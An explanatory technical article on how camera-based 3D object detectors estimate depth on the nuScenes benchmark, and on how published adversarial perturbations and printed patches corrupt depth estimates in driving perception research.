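# Depth estimation and the adversarial robustness of camera-based 3D object detection

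## Camera-based 3D detection under adversarial attack

Camera-based 3D object detection locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in three-dimensional space from camera images alone. The detector is a neural network that turns these images into a list of 3D boxes. Each box has a class (car, bicycle, traffic cone), a centre with coordinates in metres, a width, length and height, a heading angle and a velocity. A self-driving car's planning software uses these boxes to choose a path, so placing another car five metres too far away can be as dangerous as missing it.

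The usual test dataset is nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). Two cars recorded the scenes, each with six cameras covering the full circle, five radars and one LiDAR. The LiDAR is a spinning laser scanner that measures range directly, to within about 2 cm. Human annotators drew boxes around the objects in two frames per second.

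Although LiDAR is more accurate, cameras are appealing largely because they cost little. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) also credits them with dense information about what things are, and with an advantage for distant objects and traffic signs. LiDAR returns are sparse by comparison, and a thin object such as a bicycle produces few of them. But a camera does not measure distance, so the network has to infer it.

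### Why one image does not fix distance

A simple camera model shows the difficulty. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead lands on the image at

u = f·X/Z, v = f·Y/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiply X, Y and Z by the same number and u and v stay exactly where they were. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 m tall at 20 m covers 75 pixels from top to bottom. So does a 3 m van at 40 m, and so does a 7.5 cm toy at 1 m. The focal length matters too: behind a lens with f = 2,000, the 75-pixel car would be 40 m away.

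Estimating depth from a single image is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the image does not determine the answer. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014), an early neural-network treatment, named the overall scale of the scene as a large source of the uncertainty. Shape is also ambiguous. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that infinitely many 3D shapes fit any flat line drawing.

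A second view from a known position would determine an object's depth, because the distance to a point can be calculated from its shift between the two images. In nuScenes, the front and side cameras each cover 70° and point 55° apart, so neighbouring views overlap by only about 15° and most objects appear in just one image.

Depth must then be inferred from cues such as apparent size, perspective, texture and which objects hide others. People who lose the sight of one eye often recover much of their near-field depth perception by learning to use such cues, which *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) offers as evidence that the task is feasible. A network needs only the regularities of scenes that actually occur, such as cars being about 1.5 m tall and standing on the road. These regularities often suffice for relative depth, meaning the order and proportions of distances. Driving requires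 metric depth, in metres, and *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) identifies variation in focal length as a particular obstacle to estimating it. Knowledge of the camera and of typical object sizes helps, but *Any to Full* (2026) still describes the scale ambiguity as fundamentally unsolved wherever reliable metric measurements are absent.

The inference is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose a network judged distance purely from apparent height. A 1.5 m car at 40 m covers 37.5 pixels when f = 1,000. If the network measured 36.5 pixels instead, it would estimate the distance as 41.1 m, so an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by more than a metre. The estimate also depends on the image being typical, and an attacker can change that.

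### Three positions

Depth is the hardest quantity for these detectors to estimate, so it may also be the easiest to corrupt. Depth-based detectors have a depth branch, a part of the network that predicts depth across the image and uses it to place image features in 3D space. Depth-free detectors have no such branch and gather image features through learned 3D queries, though they must still estimate distance. Many detectors of both kinds merge features from their cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the scene from above.

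Xie and colleagues suggest that detectors without a depth branch may be harder to fool. They also hold that, among detectors that do estimate depth, those with more accurate depth are more robust. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead trace the weakness to the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, because the BEV map covers the whole space around the car, most of it empty, and so contains many redundant features that an attack can corrupt.

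The two claims about depth are compatible, and one group makes both. The BEV claim is harder to reconcile with them, because it implies that a depth-free detector should still be fragile if it builds a BEV map.

### Adversarial perturbations

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers keep it small by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow to any pixel value. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 means that no value may change by more than 8 in either direction.

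Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can do harm using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. This change grows with n even though each shift stays the same size. They hypothesize that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. A nuScenes camera image has 1,600 × 900 pixels in three colours, which gives an attacker 4.3 million values to shift. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel, so a detector that copes well with a grainy image may still fail under attack.

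The standard way to find a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent, the PGD attack (unrelated to PGD-Det, a detector whose name shares the initials). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

- xₜ is the image after t steps. The attack starts from the original image, often with a little random noise on top.
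- θ stands for the network's parameters, which the attacker leaves alone.
- y is the correct answer, here the true boxes.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from y.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
- sign keeps only the direction of the gradient, so that every value moves by the same amount.
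- α is that amount, the step size.
- Π is the projection. It pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.

If a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 5 and α = 2, and the gradient points upwards at every step, its value goes to 102, 104 and then 106, which the projection cuts to 105. Xie and colleagues also use ε = 5, but with a much smaller step of α = 0.1, and run between 1 and 50 steps. A pixel value therefore needs about fifty steps in the same direction to reach the limit, and their shorter attacks use only a fraction of the allowed change.

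Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoPGD, which begins with large steps and uses momentum. Whenever progress stalls, AutoPGD halves the step size and restarts from the most damaging image so far.

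The choice of attack matters because a robustness score measures a model's resistance only to the attack used. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein, however, ran a set of attacks that included AutoPGD against more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. Both studies tested image classifiers, so neither establishes how close ten or fifty steps of PGD come to the worst case for a 3D detector, which is a much larger network with many simultaneous outputs.

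The attacker also chooses which kind of error to cause by choosing L. In a classification attack, L measures the error in the predicted class, and the attack tries to make the detector label the car as a pedestrian or lower the car's score until it is no longer detected. In a localization attack, L adds up the errors in position, heading and velocity, and the attack tries to move the predicted box. The localization attack is more relevant to the dispute over depth. Xie and colleagues run the two attacks separately, whereas Zhu and colleagues maximise each detector's whole training loss, which combines both kinds of error.

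### Access, patches and realistic threats

The attacker needs θ to compute the gradient. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's parameters and gradients, and black-box otherwise. A common black-box method is to craft the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers to the target. Mądry and colleagues consider the case in which the attacker has only a rough idea of the target's architecture and training data.

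Perturbations of individual pixels are the most convenient attack to study but the least plausible on the road, because the attacker would have to alter the camera's images in real time, after the sensor captures them and before they reach the network. Xie and colleagues concede that this is hard to do, and Zhu and colleagues call such perturbations infeasible as a physical attack. An intruder with that much control over a car's computer could presumably do more harm by simpler means. Pixel attacks are still useful for measuring robustness, since they test the network almost without restriction and can be run on every detector with the same perturbation budget.

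A patch changes one small region of the image as strongly as the attacker likes and leaves the rest alone, so the attack is limited by area instead of by ε. The attacker needs access only to the scene, for example to stick a printed pattern on the back of a van. Zhu and colleagues centre a patch on each object and vary its size from 1% to 10% of the object's box in the image.

Many patch experiments are less realistic than they sound. In the white-box versions, both groups compute a new patch for every object in every frame, but a real sticker cannot change between frames. A universal patch is more realistic because it is a single pattern, optimised to work on many objects, frames or scenes. Xie and colleagues train such a patch on one detector, resize it to fit each object, and then test it on unseen scenes and, as a black-box attack, on other detectors. Zhu and colleagues add realism by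 fixing the patch to an object's surface in 3D, so that its shape changes correctly when the object moves or a second camera captures it from another angle. But they still add the patch in software, so their experiments do not account for printer colours, dirt or evening light. Xie and colleagues leave physical attacks to future work.

### How nuScenes scores a detector

Researchers measure an attack's effect by comparing a detector's scores on clean and attacked images. Most use the nuScenes validation split, which has 150 scenes and 6,019 annotated frames, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

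In the first step of scoring, a predicted box matches a true object of the same class if their centres are within a set distance of each other on the ground plane. Older benchmarks required the boxes to overlap. Caesar and colleagues dropped this requirement because a pedestrian's box is so small that a modest position error leaves no overlap, and camera detectors, which tend to make large position errors, then all score zero.

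Matching yields precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects that the detector finds). Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, excluding the region where either is below 10%. The benchmark computes AP for ten object classes at match distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and mAP is the mean over all classes and distances.

Five further numbers describe how good the matched boxes are, using the 2 m distance:

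- translation error, the distance between the centres in metres;
- scale error, 1 minus the overlap of the two boxes once their centres and headings coincide;
- orientation error, the difference in heading in radians;
- velocity error, in metres per second;
- attribute error, 1 minus the accuracy on labels such as sitting or standing.

The nuScenes Detection Score combines everything:

NDS = (5·mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))) / 10

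The sum runs over the five errors, each averaged over the classes. The cap at 1 prevents a large error from pushing the score below zero. mAP has half the total weight.

An invented example shows how strongly mAP and NDS depend on the estimated distance. Suppose the test set contains one car and the detector returns one box, which is perfect except that it lies 1.5 m too far away. The box fails to match at the 0.5 and 1 m thresholds but matches at 2 and 4 m, so mAP is 0.5. The translation error is 1.5, which is capped at 1, and the other four errors are 0, so NDS is (2.5 + 0 + 4)/10 = 0.65. If an attack pushes the box one metre further away, it matches only at 4 m, and mAP drops to 0.25. No match remains within 2 m, so the benchmark sets all five errors to 1, and NDS falls to 1.25/10 = 0.125.

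Real detectors show the same sensitivity without an attack. In the 2019 comparison by Caesar and colleagues, the camera detector MonoDIS and the LiDAR detector PointPillars had almost equal mAP (0.304 and 0.305). MonoDIS had a lower NDS (0.384 against 0.453), mainly because its average errors were larger for object centres (0.74 m against 0.52 m) and velocities (1.55 m/s against 0.32 m/s).

Xie and colleagues tested 17 detector configurations, whose NDS on clean images ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. Only one configuration kept an average NDS above 0.2 under their white-box PGD and patch attacks, and it was helped by an earlier frame that the attacks did not alter. Even these low scores may overstate the detectors' performance, since the five error terms in NDS can keep it up when few correct detections remain.

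## How camera detectors obtain depth

All the detectors in this dispute first use a backbone, a large image-recognition network, to turn each camera image into a coarser grid of feature vectors. In BEVDet and PETR, each cell of this grid covers 16 × 16 pixels, and its vector encodes what that patch and its surroundings look like. The cells don't yet have positions in metres, and the designs differ in how they get from these cells to positions in 3D space.

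Suppose a camera has f = 1,000 pixels, and one feature cell shows the middle of a car 20 m ahead. The cell is 200 pixels to the right of the image centre and 40 pixels below it. By the projection formula, X = 0.2·Z and Y = −0.04·Z, so the car's centre is 4 m to the right of the camera and 0.8 m below it. But a point 10 m ahead, 2 m to the right and 0.4 m down projects to the same pixel, as does one 30 m ahead, 6 m to the right and 1.2 m down. All these points lie on a straight line from the camera, called a ray. The pixel determines the ray but not the distance along it, which the detector has to supply.

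### One depth per object

The most direct method is to predict the distance as a number. *FCOS3D* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) adds outputs to a 2D detector. At each feature cell near the centre of an object, small output branches predict the class, the offset from the cell to the object's projected 3D centre, a depth d, the three dimensions, the heading and the velocity. The offset and the depth together give the centre in 3D. The example car is placed correctly with d = 20, but with d = 22 it moves further out along the same ray, to 4.4 m right and 22 m ahead.

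The network outputs the logarithm of the depth, up to a learned scale factor, and the detector applies an exponential to recover the depth. Raising the output from 3.0 to 3.1 raises the depth from 20.1 m to 22.2 m. The same shift of 0.1 adds about 10% at any distance, which is about 2 m for a car at 20 m and 4 m for a car at 40 m. During training, the annotated boxes supply the correct depth. Wang and colleagues measure the error in metres because this gave more accurate depth than measuring it in logarithms. They give the depth error a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the offsets and dimensions, because depths in metres are much larger numbers.

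FCOS3D processes the images from the six cameras separately and merges the predicted boxes at the end. Even when two cameras capture the same car, it does not compare the two images to estimate the car's distance.

PGD-Det builds on FCOS3D, and almost all of its additions are for estimating depth. In *Probabilistic and Geometric Depth*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replaced FCOS3D's outputs with the true values one after another and found that correcting the other outputs helped little until the depth was right. Their detector combines three estimates of each object's depth.

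PGD-Det combines two depth estimates using a single learned weight, which is the same for every image. The first estimate is a number predicted directly, as in FCOS3D. The second is the mean of a probability distribution over depths spaced 10 m apart. If the network assigns 0.6 to 20 m, 0.3 to 30 m and 0.1 to 40 m, the mean is 12 + 9 + 4 = 25 m. The average of the two largest probabilities, here 0.45, serves as a confidence score. A flat distribution of 0.25 each on 10, 20, 30 and 40 m has the same mean, but its score is only 0.25. PGD-Det multiplies this confidence score into the score it uses to rank boxes, so a car at an uncertain distance ranks lower even when its class is obvious.

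The third estimate uses the other objects in the scene. Almost everything stands on the ground, so an object whose centre appears closer to the horizon is usually further away. If two objects are equally tall and their centres lie v₁ and v₂ pixels below the horizon, then

v₁·d₁ = v₂·d₂

If a car 40 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away, a similar car 20 pixels below the horizon should be 40 m away. Objects of different heights need a correction term, f·(h₁ − h₂)/(2·v₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the predicted heights. Wang and colleagues calculate that a mismatch of 0.1 m in the assumed heights can shift the estimate by about 1.5 m for an object 30 m away. They therefore take a weighted average of the estimates from only the most reliable neighbours, which are those with confident depths, a similar class and a nearby position in the image. The network also outputs a weight for this geometric estimate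 at each location.

PGD-Det thus links objects that FCOS3D treats separately, so an error in one car's depth can spread to the next. Its training code blocks the gradient through the geometric calculation. An attacker who reuses that code gets no gradient through the calculation, even though the perturbation still changes its result.

### A depth distribution for every feature cell

FCOS3D and PGD-Det find an object in the image and then estimate its 3D position. Depth-based detectors first place image features on a BEV map and then look for objects there. Most of them use a method that Philion and Fidler (2020) developed in *Lift, Splat, Shoot* to mark vehicles and lanes on a map and to plan a path, not to detect 3D boxes.

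For each feature cell, the network outputs two things: a feature vector c, and a distribution α over a fixed set of depths. Philion and Fidler used depths from 4 to 45 m at intervals of 1 m. The "lift" step puts a copy of c at every one of these depths along the cell's ray and scales each copy by its probability:

c_d = α_d · c

The "splat" step sorts these points from all cameras into the squares of a BEV grid and adds up the vectors in each square. It ignores height, so each square includes every point directly above or below it. The grid has 200 × 200 squares, each 0.5 m wide. A second network then processes the grid like an ordinary image.

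Take the example cell with just three depth bins, at 10, 20 and 30 m, and a feature vector of two numbers, c = (5, −2). Let the network predict α = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The lift step produces three points:

| Depth bin | Position (right, ahead) | α_d | Feature α_d·c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m, 10 m | 0.1 | (0.5, −0.2) |
| 20 m | 4 m, 20 m | 0.7 | (3.5, −1.4) |
| 30 m | 6 m, 30 m | 0.2 | (1.0, −0.4) |

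The cell directly below it shows the car's bumper. Its points fall into the same three squares because it is in the same image column. If it has the vector (3, 0) and α = (0, 0.9, 0.1), it contributes (2.7, 0) at 20 m and (0.3, 0) at 30 m. The sums over both cells are (0.5, −0.2), (6.2, −1.4) and (1.3, −0.4). Most of the evidence for a car is now in the correct square, with less in the squares in front of it and behind it.

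The car's position on the map depends on α. If both cells had most of their weight at 30 m, the same vectors would have ended up in the square 6 m right and 30 m ahead. The network would still have recognised a car in the image, but it would have placed it 10 m too far away on the map.

Philion and Fidler describe two extremes for α. If all the weight is on one bin, the whole vector goes to one place, as if a laser had measured the distance. If α is uniform, every square along the ray receives the same feature, and the second network must infer the object's location from context. An older method, Orthographic Feature Transform, always spreads features uniformly. The Lift-Splat model beat it on every segmentation task, which suggests that the learned α carries useful information about depth.

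No sensor supplied that information. The only training signal is the error in the final map. If moving more of the car's features to 20 m reduces this error, the gradient raises α at 20 m. The network can therefore learn depth only where doing so reduces the map error.

### BEVDet and BEVDepth

*BEVDet* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) builds a 3D detector on this foundation, mostly from existing parts. An image encoder extracts features, a Lift-Splat module moves them to the BEV grid, a BEV encoder processes the grid, and an output stage taken from a LiDAR detector predicts the boxes. The depth bins run from 1 to 60 m. In the small version, BEVDet-Tiny, the bins are 1 m apart and the BEV grid squares are 0.8 m wide. Each 704 × 256 pixel input image becomes 44 × 16 feature cells, so six cameras and about 60 bins produce about 250,000 weighted vectors per frame.

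Like its predecessor, BEVDet learns α only from the final loss, here the detection loss. Huang and colleagues present not needing LiDAR as an advantage over earlier work. Their main difficulty was overfitting in the BEV encoder. The usual remedy is to flip, crop and rotate the training images, but the Lift-Splat module reverses these changes when it computes 3D positions, so the BEV encoder still receives features in the same places. They solved this by also flipping, scaling and rotating the BEV map together with the true boxes.

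Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) found in *BEVDepth* that the depth such a detector learns is poor over most of the image and reasonable mainly where objects touch the ground. Replacing the learned α with LiDAR depth greatly improved detection, so they made three changes.

The first is direct supervision of α, which uses LiDAR during training but leaves the finished detector needing only cameras. The training procedure projects the LiDAR points into each camera image, keeps the nearest point in each feature cell, and marks the depth bin containing that point as correct. An additional loss then penalises any difference between α and this target. The example cell would have the target (0, 1, 0), so its prediction of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) would incur a penalty even if the detector had placed the car correctly.

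The second change gives the depth branch the camera's parameters. The distance implied by an object's apparent size depends on the lens, and the cameras on a car do not all have the same field of view. BEVDepth feeds each camera's focal length, position and orientation through a small network, which rescales the image features before the depth branch uses them.

The third is a refinement module between lifting and pooling. It applies convolutions along the depth axis, so that features in the wrong depth bin can move towards the right one. Li and colleagues checked that the gain comes from mixing features along this axis. Without the module, NDS was 0.357. Mixing features only along the depth axis raised it to 0.369, while mixing them only between neighbouring image columns left it unchanged.

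| Version (nuScenes validation) | mAP | NDS | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat baseline | 0.282 | 0.327 | 0.768 m |
| + LiDAR supervision of α | 0.304 | 0.344 | 0.747 m |
| + camera parameters | 0.314 | 0.357 | 0.706 m |
| + refinement module | 0.322 | 0.367 | 0.707 m |
| + several frames | 0.330 | 0.442 | 0.699 m |

The three depth changes together add 0.04 to both scores. The largest jump in NDS comes from using several frames, which does little for mAP. Extra frames help mainly with velocity, which is hard to estimate from a single image. When later sections compare detectors by NDS, multi-frame models therefore have an advantage that has little to do with better depth.

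### Detectors without a depth branch

Depth-free detectors are meant to prevent depth errors from carrying over into the predicted boxes. In *DETR3D*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call these compounding errors and claim that their architecture is robust to errors in depth estimation because it makes no explicit depth prediction. They meant ordinary errors on clean images and did not test adversarial attacks.

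DETR3D reverses the direction of Lift-Splat. It starts from points in 3D space and goes back to the images to collect evidence. Its starting material is a set of object queries, which are learned vectors that are the same for every scene. Each of its six layers does the following:

1. A small network turns each query into a 3D reference point, a guess at the centre of an object.
2. The camera matrices project this point into every image in which it is visible.
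3. The detector reads the image features at the projected pixels, averages them and adds them to the query.
4. The queries exchange information through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on how well two vectors match.

Each query finally yields one box and one class. Training pairs every true object with exactly one query. The loss penalises errors in the paired boxes and trains the remaining queries to predict "no object".

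Three reference points at 10, 20 and 30 m along the example ray all project to the same pixel, so their queries collect the same image feature. Only the query at 20 m should report a car. The query vector, which encodes the position of the reference point, distinguishes the three. The network has to learn that a car 75 pixels tall fits a query at 20 m but not one at 10 m, where a car would be 150 pixels tall. This is the same inference from apparent size that a depth branch makes, but it takes place inside the query updates.

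Repeating the layers has limited benefit. If a layer moves a reference point along its ray, the next layer reads the same pixel, which adds no new evidence about distance. The exception is where two cameras' views overlap, because a point at the wrong distance projects to the right pixel in one image and the wrong pixel in the other. DETR3D did much better than earlier detectors in these narrow regions.

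*PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds 3D position information to the image features instead of projecting reference points. For each feature cell, it takes 64 points along the ray, spaced more widely as distance increases, and computes their 3D coordinates. A small network turns these coordinates into one vector, the position embedding, which PETR adds to the cell's image feature. The queries, which start from learned 3D anchor points, then attend to all cells from all cameras.

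The 64 points resemble the depth bins of Lift-Splat, but PETR assigns no probabilities to them. The embedding encodes which ray a cell lies on, but not where on the ray the object is. Because it depends only on the camera's parameters, it can be computed before the car sets off, and changing the pixels cannot alter it. The pseudo-code in *FQ-PETR* (2025), a later low-precision version, shows that PETR adds the embedding only to the attention "keys", which determine how much weight each cell receives. The "values", which are the content the query takes from each cell, remain plain image features. Position therefore influences which cells a query uses, but the evidence about distance must come from the appearance of the car in those cells.

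BEVFormer combines queries with a BEV grid by giving each square of the grid its own query. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to build the grid without relying on depth information, because Lift-Splat methods are sensitive to depth errors. The detector places reference points at several preset heights above each square, projects them into the images, and samples the features around the projected pixels. Learned weights determine how much each sample counts. Another attention step brings in the BEV map from the previous moment, shifted to compensate for the car's movement.

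In the example, the squares at (2, 10), (4, 20) and (6, 30) m all have reference points that project close to the same pixel, so the car's features are available to all three. The attention weights and later layers must keep those features in the square at 20 m and suppress them in the other two. The previous map can help because it was computed when the camera had a different position and view, but it also depends on earlier inferences of the same kind.

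These detectors still make substantial position errors on clean images. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the average translation error was 0.711 m for the PETR model with the best NDS, 0.716 m for DETR3D, 0.725 m for FCOS3D and 0.683 m for PGD-Det. They attribute PGD-Det's lower error to its explicit depth supervision. Removing the depth branch eliminates one possible source of failure but does not resolve the depth ambiguity of the image.

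### Explicit and implicit depth

The two families differ in whether depth is explicit. In FCOS3D and BEVDet, a researcher can read the predicted depth inside the network, compare it with LiDAR, train it directly or replace it. In DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer, depth is implicit, and the distance estimate is visible only in the final boxes. An attacker can corrupt either kind of depth through the image. Most of the direct evidence about depth comes from depth-based detectors, because researchers can measure or correct depth inside the network only when it is explicit.

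The families overlap somewhat. A Lift-Splat detector with a uniform α spreads each feature along its whole ray, and must then solve much the same problem as BEVFormer. Lift-Splat detectors do this to some degree in practice, since Li and colleagues found that their baseline still detected many objects when they replaced α with random depth values.

The term "depth-free" describes a detector's architecture, but the backbone has often already been trained to predict depth. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* that it has become standard practice to initialise the backbone with weights from FCOS3D, which predicts depth. Another common choice is to first train the backbone to estimate depth on a separate driving dataset. Starting from FCOS3D weights raised DETR3D's NDS from 0.374 to 0.425 and cut its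 translation error from 0.860 to 0.773 m.

Later designs explicitly combine the two approaches. *3DPPE* (Shu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) adds depth prediction to a PETR-style detector and encodes the point at the predicted depth instead of the whole ray. *DFA3D* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) spreads image features along their rays according to a depth distribution, as Lift-Splat does. Queries then sample the result in 3D, so two queries on the same ray no longer collect the same feature. *FB-BEV* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) fills a BEV grid by lifting, then refines it by projecting grid squares back into the images. It gives less weight to samples whose predicted depth differs from the square's distance.

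Other work keeps the depth-free architecture but addresses the depth ambiguity differently. StreamPETR (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) passes object queries from one frame to the next, so that a car's earlier position informs the new estimate. *Ray Denoising* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) changes only the training, by placing extra queries at wrong distances along the ray through each true object and training the network to reject them.

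Detectors in both families now commonly use backbones with some depth training and keep a memory of earlier frames, and many query-based detectors also have a depth branch. However, the robustness dispute is based mainly on designs from 2021 and 2022, where the contrast between the families is clearer.

Xie and colleagues count DETR3D and PETR as BEV-based in their results, although neither builds a BEV grid. Both predict boxes in a 3D space shared by all cameras. Of the detectors in the table below, only BEVFormer has a BEV grid but no depth branch, so it is the most useful one for separating the effect of depth from the effect of BEV features.

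| Design | Per-pixel depth | Per-object depth | Implicit depth | Depth supervision | Explicit BEV grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | yes | no | depth of annotated objects | no |
| PGD-Det | no | yes, three estimates blended | no | depth of annotated objects | no |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | yes, as a distribution | no | partly | none, only the map loss | yes |
| BEVDet | yes, as a distribution | no | partly | none, only the detection loss | yes |
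| BEVDepth | yes, as a distribution | no | partly | LiDAR points | yes |
| DETR3D | no | no | yes | only through box positions | no |
| PETR | no | no | yes | only through box positions | no |
| BEVFormer | no | no | yes | only through box positions | yes |

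## The case that estimated depth is a weak point

The case against estimated depth rests on two claims. A modest depth error is enough to make an otherwise correct 3D box wrong, and attackers have repeatedly caused much larger errors. The first claim follows from geometry and is hard to dispute. The second is based on experiments, most of which attacked networks that only estimate depth and don't detect objects.

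### From a depth error to a misplaced box

Once a detector has found an object in the image, it can compute the object's position by running the projection formula backwards. Let u be the pixel column of the object's centre and u₀ the column at the middle of the image. Then

X = (u − u₀)·Z/f

The camera's calibration supplies f and u₀, and the object's outline gives a good idea of u. That leaves Z. If the detector overestimates the depth by ΔZ, the sideways position changes by

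ΔX = (u − u₀)·ΔZ/f = X·ΔZ/Z

The same holds for the height Y. All three coordinates therefore change by the same percentage, and the box slides along the camera ray.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 m ahead whose centre lies 200 pixels to the right of the image centre is 6 m to the right of the camera. Overestimating its depth by 10% puts the box 33 m ahead and 6.6 m to the right, which is an error of √(3² + 0.6²) ≈ 3.06 m on the ground plane. The box then matches the car only at the 4 m threshold. As in the earlier one-car example, mAP falls to 0.25 and NDS to 0.125, even if the box is otherwise perfect.

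Errors of similar size in the other outputs lower the score far less. If the detector misjudged u by 8 pixels, half the width of a feature cell, the predicted car would shift sideways by 8 × 30/1,000 = 0.24 m and still match at every distance threshold. If the detector made the car 10% too long, wide and high, the overlap with the true box would be 1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75, so the scale error would be 0.25 and NDS would still be 0.975.

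The tolerance for depth errors also shrinks with distance. For a car straight ahead, these are the largest errors at which the box still matches:

| Distance to the car | Match at 0.5 m | Match at 1 m | Match at 2 m | Match at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 m | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30 m | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 50 m | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

In a depth-based detector, the depth error arises before the detector predicts any box. Changing a car's estimated depth from 30 m to 33 m moves its features almost four cells further out on BEVDet-Tiny's grid. The benchmark penalises errors in both directions equally, but on the road, a car that seems too far away makes the planner brake late, while one that seems too close makes it brake unnecessarily.

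### Attacks on depth networks

Monocular depth networks, which estimate a depth for every pixel from a single image, were an early target for physical attacks. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), Yamanaka and colleagues placed printed patches in the scene, aiming only to corrupt the estimated depth around the patch itself. They believed they were the first to attack such networks in real scenes, and they suggested that the networks are vulnerable because they depend too much on cues unrelated to depth.

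Later attacks aimed to corrupt the estimated depth of a whole object. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, tested patches on vehicles, pedestrians and traffic barriers in 100 scenes from KITTI, an older driving dataset. They placed each object 7 m from the camera, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. A patch covering one ninth of a vehicle's rear caused a mean depth error of 16.84 m on the network Monodepth2, 15.23 m on DepthHints and 6.31 m on Manydepth. The estimated depth of a car 7 m away can be at most 7 m too short, so most of the error on Monodepth2 must have made the car appear farther away. On that network, about 65% of the vehicle's pixels were wrong by at least 10 m, so the error extended well beyond the patch.

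These averages depend heavily on the set-up. When Cheng and colleagues put patches of the same size at fixed positions on the vehicle instead of searching for the best place, the depth error on Monodepth2 ranged from 3.23 to 14.95 m. The error shrank as the vehicle moved further away, but stayed above 3 m at all tested distances up to 35 m. It also varied between the other objects. On Manydepth, it was only 3.57 m for the traffic barrier but 10.15 m for the pedestrian.

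Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, covered the entire vehicle with a repeating texture. They tested four networks on 6,124 images from a driving simulator, with the camera in the same 3 to 15 m range that they had used for training:

| Depth network | Mean error, random texture | Mean error, adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|
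| Monodepth2 | 3.07 m | 12.75 m |
| DepthHints | 2.83 m | 10.31 m |
| Manydepth | 1.09 m | 6.78 m |
| Robustdepth | 0.24 m | 2.24 m |

The random texture serves as a control for the effect of an unusual paint job, which accounts for about 3 m of error on Monodepth2. Optimising the pattern adds nearly 10 m. Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad weather, had by far the smallest error, so the weakness varies widely between depth networks.

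Outside the simulator, Zheng, Lin and colleagues pasted the texture on a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla and photographed it with a phone. The mean error on Monodepth2 was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors. This error is the difference between the network's depth predictions for the plain model and the textured model. Cheng and colleagues also compared predictions under attack with the network's own prediction for the clean object. Both studies therefore measure how far an attack can move the estimate, which is the right quantity for robustness, but they don't compare the estimate with a measured distance.

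The two sets of results are also not directly comparable. When Zheng, Lin and colleagues retrained the earlier patch method on their own data and spread its patterns over whole vehicles, it caused an error of 5.62 m on Monodepth2, compared with the original 16.84 m.

Some attacks target a particular depth cue. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) observed that depth networks depend heavily on perspective cues, and in *π-Jack* they designed a patch to interfere with them. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that π-Jack is a black-box attack. The patch shifted estimated depth by about 10.1 m in physical tests, and it led to faulty lane changes, sudden braking and collisions in an end-to-end driving simulation.

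Another attack from 2024 puts the patch on the road instead of the vehicle and disguises it as a road marking. According to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the attack exploits the networks' strong dependence on the road surface. This fits with the geometry that PGD-Det uses deliberately, in which height in the image indicates distance for objects standing on flat ground. An attacker may therefore be able to change a car's estimated distance without touching the car.

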